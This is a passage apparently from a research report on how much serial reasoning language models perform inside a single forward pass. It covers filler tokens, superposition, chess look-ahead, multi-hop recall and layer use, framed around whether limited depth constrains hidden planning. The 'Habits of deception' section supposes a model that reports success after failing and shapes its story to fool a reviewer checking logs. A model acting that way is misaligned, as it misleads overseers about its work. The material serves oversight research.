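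The main restriction is the number of states, because the general construction uses vectors about that long. A machine that tracks ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states, which is manageable, but one that tracks 30 has more than a billion. A plan that depends on what several people know could easily involve that many facts. Particular machines may have more efficient shortcuts, as the corridor does, but a given machine isn't guaranteed to have one.

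A model could also try to handle the inputs in blocks, without exploiting any structure. To cover 100 inputs in ten layers, it would have to process ten inputs in each layer. If every input had ten possible values, each layer would have to distinguish ten billion sequences.

Transformers can learn shortcuts through training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate, but training was unstable. On the light-switch task, accuracy fell when presses were more or less frequent than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. The models had apparently learned to count the presses and look up the answer for that count, which fails for counts they had rarely seen. A recurrent network that updated its state at every press did not have this problem. A shortcut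 learned for familiar calculations may therefore fail in an unusual situation.

### Comparing many plans at once

Planning can take a person a long time simply because there are many options. Someone looking three moves ahead, with ten options for each move, has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 lines to consider and has to go through them more or less one by one. A parallel machine can play out and score all 1,000 at the same time, then pick the best in ten rounds of pairwise elimination.

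Looking further ahead adds few rounds but a great many lines:

| Moves ahead | Lines to compare | Knockout rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 million | 20 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 34 |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 67 |

A 100-layer model might have enough depth for ten moves but far too little width. Even with a context of a million tokens and one line of moves stored at each token, it would run out of space after six moves.

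The number of lines matters less when many of them lead to the same situation, because the model has to store only the best way to reach each situation. If there are 100 possible situations and every action's outcome is certain, a table of 100 × 100 entries can replace the ten billion lines. The model can merge stages in pairs, as in the easy, deterministic version of the planning problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied.

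Skilled people instead handle the explosion by examining a few lines and using each result to choose where to look next. If they find that a tempting first move loses at once, they drop it and the 100 lines that begin with it. This takes far fewer evaluations, but each one has to wait for the one before. A model that searches in parallel cannot skip lines this way, because it evaluates them all before it knows which are hopeless.

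Scoring a plan may take many sequential steps. If the model must work out how a suspicious reviewer would respond to the plan, and then how to answer that response, scoring 1,000 plans in parallel takes at least as many layers as scoring one.

### Filler text

Extra text lets a model do more computation in parallel, even if the text is meaningless. Suppose a prompt has 50 dots between the question and the answer. The model computes a vector for each dot at every layer, and it can use information from the question to compute these vectors and then use them to compute the answer. But the dots are the same for every question, so they carry no information from the top layer back to the bottom. The longest chain of dependent steps must still fit in one forward pass, so the ceiling that He and colleagues describe applies to filler text too.

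In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use this room. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The numbers 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model was 100% accurate with dots and 66% accurate without them, which is close to guessing.

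The dots make the following method possible:

1. Each dot adds up one pair of numbers.
2. In the next layer, each dot checks whether some third number cancels its sum.
3. The answer position checks whether any dot has found a match.

A problem of choosing k items from a list of n can use up to nᵏ dots, one for each combination, so exponential growth in width makes the text exponentially long.

The model learned this only when its training included written solutions whose steps were independent of each other. Training on dots alone didn't help, nor did training on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results. Tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had also found no benefit from filler on ordinary benchmarks, and Pfau and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to gain from it.

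Later models do gain from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research with first showing this for leading models. On questions that chain three facts together, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

The effect varies widely between models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. One task was a calculation with five to seven nested operations, and the other was multiplying two four-digit numbers. These are five of the results, without and with filler:

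| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

A higher score with filler tokens does not prove that the model was working on the problem at those tokens. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the benefit remained even when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from receiving any information from the question. The filler may only have changed how the model distributed its attention. Filler can also reduce accuracy, which fell almost to zero when lists of animals or fruits made another Qwen model stop following the answer format.

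Brauer and colleagues provide better evidence, because they looked inside the models. One of their tasks used problems like this: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The solution runs 51 → 102 → 81 → 243 → 164. Dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 on such problems from 31% to 61%. To see where it did the work, the researchers converted the vectors at each layer and position into the numbers they most resembled:

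- **Without filler**, the values appeared at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher layers.
- **With 25 dots**, the values appeared in the same order up the layers but spread across the dots.
- **With written reasoning**, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

So the dots seem to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions, as the theory predicts. The model also used what it stored at those positions. When the researchers copied the cached vectors for the dots from one problem into another, the first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible answers.

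Depth probably wasn't what limited the model on this serial calculation, since four operations are few for a model with about 60 layers. The extra room provided by filler may have made each operation more reliable. An improvement from filler on a serial problem therefore doesn't show that the filler added serial depth.

### Packing many features into one vector

A model can also do parallel work within a single vector. Researchers call this superposition, a word they use in two senses. A vector may store many features of the text together, for example that a word is French, is a noun and is part of a quotation. Or it may carry forward several rival answers to one question, such as Paris, Rome and Madrid.

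A model stores features in a vector by giving each feature its own direction and adding up the directions of the features present. If the directions are exactly perpendicular, the model can read each feature without interference from the others, but a vector with d entries has room for only d such directions. It has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically overlap by only about 2%, so a model could give each of a million features its own direction.

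The tighter limit is on how many features can be present at once, because the small overlaps add up. If k features are present, each with strength 1, reading any one of them picks up interference of about

√(k / d)

Suppose the model treats a feature as present if its measured strength is above one half. With a million possible features, the worst error will be about five times the typical one, so typical interference has to stay below about 0.1. This limits k to about d/100, or roughly 25 features in a vector with 2,560 entries and 120 in GPT-3's vectors. These figures are rough because trained models can arrange directions better than chance and may use better methods to read them.

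*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the nominal capacity of a 2,560-entry vector at 40,960 bits. Specifying which 25 of a million features are present takes only about 400 bits, or 1% of that. This is still more than 20 written tokens can hold, and there is a separate vector at every position. Packing features together therefore lets a layer work on many intermediate results at once, but the next layer still cannot start until that layer finishes.

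### Carrying many candidates forward

Rival candidates matter most when a model feeds its vectors back to itself, as in COCONUT. A written token names one option, while a vector might keep several alive. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how this could speed up a search. The model receives a list of one-way roads, a starting town and two possible destinations, only one of which it can reach. The search works like this:

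1. The first vector represents the starting town.
2. At each latent step, attention finds every road that leaves a town already in the vector and adds the towns at the other end.
3. When the vector contains every town within reach, the model checks which destination is among them.

If no shortest route on the map uses more than D roads, D latent steps are enough, even for a two-layer transformer. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer writing ordinary tokens takes on the order of n² steps for n towns, although nobody has proved that so many are necessary.

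This search also avoids some of the exponential growth in lines. Ten junctions with three exits each give 59,049 routes, but if the map has only 100 towns, the vector never has to hold more than 100 items. This is because it records which towns the model can reach, not how to reach them. Finding an actual route, or the best one, takes further work.

The proof gives every token in the vocabulary its own exactly perpendicular direction, so the candidates do not interfere. It sets aside three blocks of the vector for these directions, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require a vector with more than 300,000 entries, about 25 times as many as GPT-3's. In a narrower model the candidates would overlap, and interference would limit how many it could carry.

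In experiments, a two-layer model trained with latent steps beat a 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning. The two-layer model's vectors held several branches of the search, although it was trained only on the best route. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. In that model, the preference for particular next steps stays limited during training, so the search never narrows fully to one branch.

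Ordinary language models do not seem to search in parallel when they receive blended tokens, which are weighted averages used in place of a single chosen token. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Averaged over eight benchmarks, each model scored 2 to 6 points lower with blended tokens than with ordinary sampled tokens.

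To find out why, they compared one model's prediction after a blend with its predictions after each of the blend's two most likely tokens alone. The prediction after the blend nearly always matched the one after the top token, and was usually very different from the one after the second. They also made blends with 60% of one token and 40% of another. Signs of both continuations grew over the first two or three layers, but then the 60% token's continuation took over and the other faded. Wu and colleagues improved the results by adding randomness to the blends, which sometimes lets a different token dominate.

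The two findings are compatible because the models were trained differently. Wu and colleagues tested models trained on ordinary text and never on blends, while Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a model to search with its own vectors. Carrying rival candidates forward therefore looks like a skill that a model can learn but does not gain from a richer input alone. The test with blends also does not settle whether a model weighs several candidates within a single forward pass.

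Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler might help with this kind of internal search. After reinforcement learning with filler, Qwen3-235B was more likely to get at least one right answer in eight attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt hardly improved. They call the idea speculative because greater variety between attempts would be enough to explain the result.

### Which tasks stay long

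The safety argument from serial depth assumes that a task with many steps for a person also has many steps for a model. Whether it does depends on what makes the task long:

| Why the task takes a person many steps | What parallel work can do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A long chain of lookups or fixed rules | Reduce n steps to about log n | Access to the whole chain and a manageable number of states |
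| Many separate options to compare | Evaluate them together | Width that grows exponentially with the length of the plan, unless lines rejoin |
| Many intermediate results to keep track of | Store them in one vector or spread them over filler | Low interference, or extra text |
| Many branches to explore | Carry them forward together | Suitable training and one latent step for each move |
| Each result determines what to work out next | No general shortcut known | Serial depth or written reasoning |

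The assumption is safe only for tasks like those in the last row. A person's working time doesn't show which row a task belongs in, because people do nearly all of this work one step at a time. Someone might spend an hour comparing 1,000 simple plans and an hour following one argument in which every step depends on the last, but only the argument has to take a model many sequential steps.

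## Retrieving answers worked out during training

Depth limits how many sequential steps a model can work through in a forward pass, but the model doesn't have to rederive a conclusion it learned in training. Similarly, a mathematician may need a week to prove a theorem but only a second to recall it. The model can therefore retrieve a conclusion in a few steps even if deriving it would take a long argument in which each step depends on the last.

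### A table of every possible answer

In the extreme case, a machine could hold a conversation by looking up every reply, without working anything out. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a hypothetical table that lists every possible conversation up to some maximum length, with a suitable reply to each. The table would be finite but far too large to fit in the observable universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ different texts of only 16 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

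*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a person could not search a table of answers to every possible input fast enough to be convincing. A circuit could, because it can compare the input with every row at once. If the input has n bits, the table has 2ⁿ rows. Checking a row takes about log₂ n rounds, and combining the rows in pairs to pick out the matching answer takes n more rounds. The circuit's depth therefore depends only on the length of the input, however hard the answers were to work out.

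The lookup table does not reduce the depth of an ordinary transformer. A 1,000-token prompt holds about 17,000 bits, so the lookup takes about 17,000 rounds, compared with 9,300 steps for a 100-layer model. But if that model fed its vectors back to itself for 1,000 latent steps, its depth would be 9.3 million, more than 500 times that of the table. A definition of depth that allowed the table would give this model a depth of 17,000, although it runs through millions of steps in sequence.

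This is why both formal definitions limit the size of the circuit. Redwood's ceiling of 10²⁶ gates allows a table of roughly every five-token prompt, but not every six-token prompt. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the ceiling is still about a million times higher than today's leading models need. They can set it this high because complexity theorists doubt that moderate extra width can generally replace depth.

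Brown-Cohen and colleagues also advise anyone who bases real decisions on the measure to consider only circuits that experts judge "natural" or "reasonable". Their size limit might still allow another impractical shortcut that nobody has thought of, which would make a deep model look shallow.

Neither limit prevents a model from storing a partial table of answers. A model can easily store the answers to a million common questions. Its depth figure is the same whether it recalls an answer or works one out, because it runs through the same layers in both cases.

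### Serial work done in advance

The answers a neural network retrieves are worked out in training, which is itself a long serial process because each update to the weights starts from the result of the one before. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 16-layer chess model with 10 million updates. Each update runs forward and then backward through the layers, so training forms a chain of about 320 million layer-steps, while the finished model judges a move in 16.

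Sheffield and colleagues note that a naive reading of their definition would give every model an enormous depth, because training carries information from the top layers back to the bottom. They leave the work that went into the weights out of the depth figure because they see training as something a company does to a model, separate from the model's own reasoning on a task.

Training can also absorb reasoning that a model used to write down. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with models that wrote out their working. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model first learned to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then deleted the first token of the working from the training examples and trained the model further, deleted the next token, and continued until the model gave 408 immediately. These are some of their results:

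| Task and model | With written steps | Steps gradually removed | Trained without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

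The nine-digit problems originally took 246 tokens of working. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so removing the working shortened the longest possible chain of computation by nearly 3,000 layer-steps. Multiplication never needed such a long chain, because a constant-depth threshold circuit can solve it. The model also still writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the last, using a new forward pass for each digit.

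Memorised answers cannot explain the result, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and the training set contained only 808,000 problems. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reverse-engineered a model trained in this way and found that it had learned to combine digits from distant parts of the problem, as multiplication requires. Ordinary training does not encourage a model to learn this. The model learned a method from the written steps and carries it out anew for each problem.

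Other reasoning was harder to absorb. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small still had to write out some of its working, although it could drop enough to run four times as fast with more than 70% accuracy. On school mathematics, Phi-3 did hardly better than if it had never seen any working. The training method also matters. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method in which one model wrote out its reasoning and another learned to predict the first model's internal vectors from the question alone. With this method, GPT-2 Small solved only 10% of five-digit multiplications.

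A shallow model can also learn reasoning from a much deeper one, and Sheffield and colleagues want developers to disclose this kind of training. The shallow model's depth figure would correctly stay low, since the model runs in few steps, but it would not reflect how many steps went into what the model learned.

### Grandmaster chess in 16 layers

Strong chess programs usually search, meaning they play out many sequences of moves and compare the results. Ruoss and colleagues used one such program, Stockfish, to score 15.3 billion moves. At 50 milliseconds per move, this would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained their 16-layer model to predict the scores. To choose a move, the model scores each legal move in a separate forward pass and plays the one with the highest score, without explicitly playing out any sequences.

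In fast games against people on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2,299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from positions that had appeared in training. When its five best moves all looked almost certain to win, the model tended to switch between plans, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among those moves.

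In a tournament, the model finished 412 rating points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores, which implies that it would win about 9% of the points in a match between them.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the model learned an approximation of Stockfish's search rather than simply memorising positions. That leaves open how it judges a new position. It might work through a few moves inside the forward pass, or apply rules of thumb, tuned by years of Stockfish's search, about which pieces look exposed.

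They also compared smaller models with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. If good play depended on working through moves one after another, one might expect accuracy to keep rising beyond eight layers. But the deeper models were also narrower, so each of their layers could do less.

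### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, another strong chess program, provides more direct evidence. Its 15-layer network learned from games the program played against itself, using search to choose moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without search, so it had a single forward pass for each position. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not.

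In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela holds a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the vector for h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers replaced that vector with one from a slightly altered position.

Replacing the vector for the third move's square at layer 10 had an average effect, across all the puzzles, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent cut was from 50% to about 37%. A simple classifier could also predict the third move from the network's vectors with 92% accuracy.

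One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles in which Leela was likely to look ahead, and they do not claim that it does so in every position. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the fifth move, faint traces of the seventh, and signs that the network considers alternative lines. Cruz adds that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

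The network's internal computation does not replace a full search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, adding a search of 400 simulations raised a Leela network's rating from 2,292 to 2,858.

Stored preferences can also override what look-ahead finds within a single forward pass. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but did not choose it in the final output. Leela showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but its last layers shifted towards safer moves, while the solution usually involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's vectors to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

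### Separating recall from calculation

Outside researchers usually cannot examine the internals of leading language models, so they change the questions. The simplest control is to generate new problems, such as multiplying random nine-digit numbers. A model cannot have stored all the answers, but it may have stored a method or a rule of thumb that works for all problems of that kind.

Researchers can also put invented facts in the prompt, for example that a made-up woman was born in a made-up town with a certain mayor. If they then ask who the mayor of her birthplace is, the model cannot recall the answer from training. But it also does not have to retrieve the facts from its weights, so the test measures a somewhat different skill.

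A third approach is to change the rules or the starting conditions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used positions from ordinary games to train a chess model the same size as Ruoss and colleagues'. They first removed any position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. The model still made legal moves in such positions 97% of the time. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the rules carried over much better than the strategy. The model made legal moves 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time.

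The result of such a test can depend on the opponent. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, the model fell from third to fifth place among six players in a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish. Yet its rating on Lichess, where it played people and other programs, was about the same as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because people rely on memorised openings too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both variants.

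In Horde, another variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The model came last. But its only input is the board, which does not indicate that the goal has changed, so the result does not show whether the model could have adapted if its input had included the new goal.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested general language models from 2025 and early 2026 on 500 positions of each of three kinds. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings, while the figures for GPT-5 come from a run with moderate reasoning:

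| Position | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 | Tokens used per move, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3,426 |
| Reached by 20 random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% | 11,800 |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% | 16,953 |

The rules are the same on every board, so Pleiss and colleagues consider the rise in illegal moves their best evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns. The comparison is imperfect because a random board can start with the player to move already in check, which makes most moves illegal, and because nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers in invalid notation. The overall pattern also held, however, when the researchers scored the moves in a second notation.

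Move quality also fell, but Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar positions may simply be harder. GPT-5 used about five times as many reasoning tokens on random boards as on familiar ones. This would make sense if recall normally saves it serial work, but harder positions could have the same effect.

### Habits of deception

A model can also deceive by recall. Suppose it has learned in training to report success after failing a task. Doing so again takes very little depth, because the model only has to recognise the failure and produce the familiar report, so a low depth figure does not rule out this behaviour. Adapting the deception to a new situation may take more depth. If a new reviewer checks the log files, the model has to work out what the logs will show and then find an explanation that fits them, and it may have no stored answer for either step. Even then, rules of thumb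 from similar situations could supply part of the answer, as they may for a chess model on a board it has never seen.

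## How much of its depth a model uses

A model with 80 layers can take at most 80 successive dependent steps, one per layer, before it produces its next token, but it may take far fewer. Each layer adds its result to a shared vector, and the next layer doesn't have to use that result. If layers 50 and 51 both use only what layer 40 left in the vector, they count as one step in the chain, as though they ran in parallel. A trained model's effective depth is the number of successive dependent steps it carries out. Nobody can count these steps directly in a large model, so researchers look for indirect signs of them.

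### Removing layers one at a time

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer open model from Meta, on ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed. They recorded the largest change at any position, so that even a rarely used link between layers would show up.

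Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers computed a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. Both affected the next-token prediction about equally. The second-half layers therefore do useful work, but mostly independently of one another. Except for a few at the very top, they also had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mainly adjust the probabilities of the next token. If the upper 40 layers were completely independent, a circuit could run them all at once, and the longest chain would be about 41 layers instead of 80.

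They also looked for signs that longer calculations use more layers. If a model works through a sum in order, a number it needs at the end should stay important until a later layer than one it needs at the start. They tested this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by erasing the information at one token at a time, at each layer in turn. All the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model, and none mattered much after that. Depth use also did not rise with the difficulty of competition problems or the number of facts a question combined.

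The result for competition problems is weak evidence about reasoning without writing, because the answers to those problems are written solutions, and a model that can read its earlier working needs only a small step for each new token. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 do a four-step calculation without writing, the intermediate values did appear in order from lower to higher layers.

### Where the building stops

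Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, put numbers on such signs for the open Qwen2.5 models. They located three points in each model:

- the layer where the network stops mostly erasing information from the vector and starts reinforcing it
- the layer where the gap between the model's provisional prediction and its final one falls below half its maximum
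- the layer where the five likeliest tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%

These are the results on school mathematics, as a share of all layers:

| Model | Layers | Erasing turns to reinforcing | Prediction gap halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
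| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The shares change little with size, so a deeper model seems to stretch the same pattern over more layers. Csordás and colleagues found the same. When they used the vectors of a 28-layer Qwen model to predict those of a 48-layer one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. Hu and colleagues also found that the shares did not increase on harder problems, or in versions trained to write long reasoning. Those versions seem to have improved by writing more rather than by using more of their depth on each token.

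The three measures give different estimates of how much depth is unused. In the 32B model, one puts the boundary at layer 46 and another at layer 60. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, and for one small model the second measure gives 7% on school mathematics but 89% on harder competition problems. None of the three counts dependent steps, because layers below the boundary may also run in parallel.

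Layers that seem unnecessary for one task may be essential for another. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that early layers matter most for retrieval, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning. Csordás and colleagues cite an earlier experiment where removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a general-knowledge test but a larger effect on mathematics.

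### Looking up two facts in a row

To name the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born, a model has to recall that she was born in Mexico and then recall Mexico's capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the unstated middle answer, Mexico, the bridge. If the model recalls these facts in order, it must find the bridge in a lower layer and the capital in a higher one.

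Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such questions in six open models of the time. One example was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They took the model's vector for "Imagine" at each layer, inserted it into a different prompt and had the model describe it, to see when "John Lennon" first appeared. They did the same at the end of the question for "Yoko Ono". The table gives the average layer for questions the model got right and for questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately:

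| Model | Layers | Bridge, right / wrong | Final answer, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |

In most of the models, the bridge appeared in a later layer when the answer was wrong. Biran and colleagues suggest that by then the vector had passed the layers that store the second fact and could not return to them. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model again from there. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. The test was lenient because it counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. The result shows that a second pass through the lower layers can help, but it doesn't establish how often lateness caused the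 errors.

Models don't always resolve the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the answer to a later hop can be readable before the bridge entity is. It attributes this to early layers recalling several candidates at once and deeper layers amplifying the ones that fit.

Reading out results layer by layer can also mislead. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a small looped model on a task whose input contained a leak the model could exploit. Simple classifiers detected the exploit perfectly from the vectors at every loop, but they did equally well from the input alone. Finding a result in a layer therefore does not prove that the model computed it there.

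### Two and three hops in newer models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested leading models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right at its best setting. Claude Opus 4 got 17%, or 31% with filler text, and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, or 60% with filler. On three-hop questions without filler, Opus 4 got 5% and Gemini got 18%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly. He estimates a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

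Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain the failures. A shortage of layers is also unlikely to explain them, because Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question. The model can attend to facts in the prompt at every layer, while a fact in the weights may be available only in certain layers.

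Another of Greenblatt's tests supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, which it can look up in parallel. When asked to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which takes one more lookup after the addition, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

### Are the facts stored in the right order?

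This problem could grow quickly with the number of facts a model needs. Suppose each fact sits in one layer, chosen at random, and the model needs k facts in sequence. Only one of the k! possible orders puts every fact in a later layer than the fact it depends on, so the chance of success is 1/k!, or 1/2 for two facts, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four.

Storing facts more than once improves the odds. With two copies of each of two facts, the lookup fails only if both copies of the second fact lie below both copies of the first, which happens in one arrangement out of six. Running the whole stack twice helps even more, because the second run gives the model another chance at any fact it has already passed:

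| Facts in sequence | One copy, one run | Two copies, one run | One copy, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 52% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 25% | 50% |

A 32-layer stack run twice has the same depth as 64 separate layers. But if each model stores every fact once, the looped one can complete five times as many three-fact chains. The 64-layer model could match it by storing every fact in both halves, but this would take extra parameters. *Towards smaller language models via layer looping* proves that a looped mixture-of-experts model can answer questions with any number of hops using a number of parameters proportional to the number of facts.

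Gemini 3 Pro's scores without filler, 46% and 18%, are close to 1/2 and 1/6. This is probably a coincidence, because Opus 4 scored far lower and filler raised Gemini's scores without moving any facts to different layers.

The order of facts across layers is not the only obstacle. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an attempt to train invented facts into a model's layers in the right order, but the model could not combine them. Models could, however, combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) cites work that traces such failures to upper layers, which turn the intermediate result into an output instead of using it in the next step of reasoning.

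According to *Latent Fact Composition*, looped models also need training data in which combinations of facts are common before they can combine facts that never appeared in a combination during training. In the two successes it cites, the training data had about 7 and 13 combined facts for each individual fact.

The doubling trick that speeds up a treasure hunt needs every clue to be in the prompt, so it does not help when the facts are in the weights. In that case, the model cannot look up the second fact until it has found the first. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers on two to four hops and found that the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops, while the amount of training data required grew exponentially.

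OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly reuses its layers, does unusually well on long chains of reasoning. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For one question, the model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only as the furthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. When it also identified the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20% and Sol 0%.

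Subramani suggests that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, as in the last column of the table. That would explain a large gain from a small increase in depth. But Subramani chose the questions by hand, and the two models may differ in many other ways. OpenAI attributes Astra's ability to greater intelligence, not to recurrence.

### Steps that do no reasoning

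Some of the steps counted in a model's depth could not contribute to reasoning even if the model used them fully. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each layer twice runs Sinkhorn-Knopp, a procedure that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a small table so that they add up to the same total. Each rescaling depends on the result of the previous one, so Sheffield and colleagues count 100 steps per run, or 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 steps in all. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it cannot do any planning.

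Removing the rescaling steps would shorten the model's longest path by only 25%, because other calculations run in parallel and one of those paths would then be the longest.

Sheffield and colleagues discuss three repairs:

- **Exclude such steps case by case.** A company would only have to disclose how much arithmetic they involve and how many learned weights they use. This works for DeepSeek's rescaling, but other cases may be less clear. The extra depth in Kimi-K3, for example, comes from layers that do carry information through the text.
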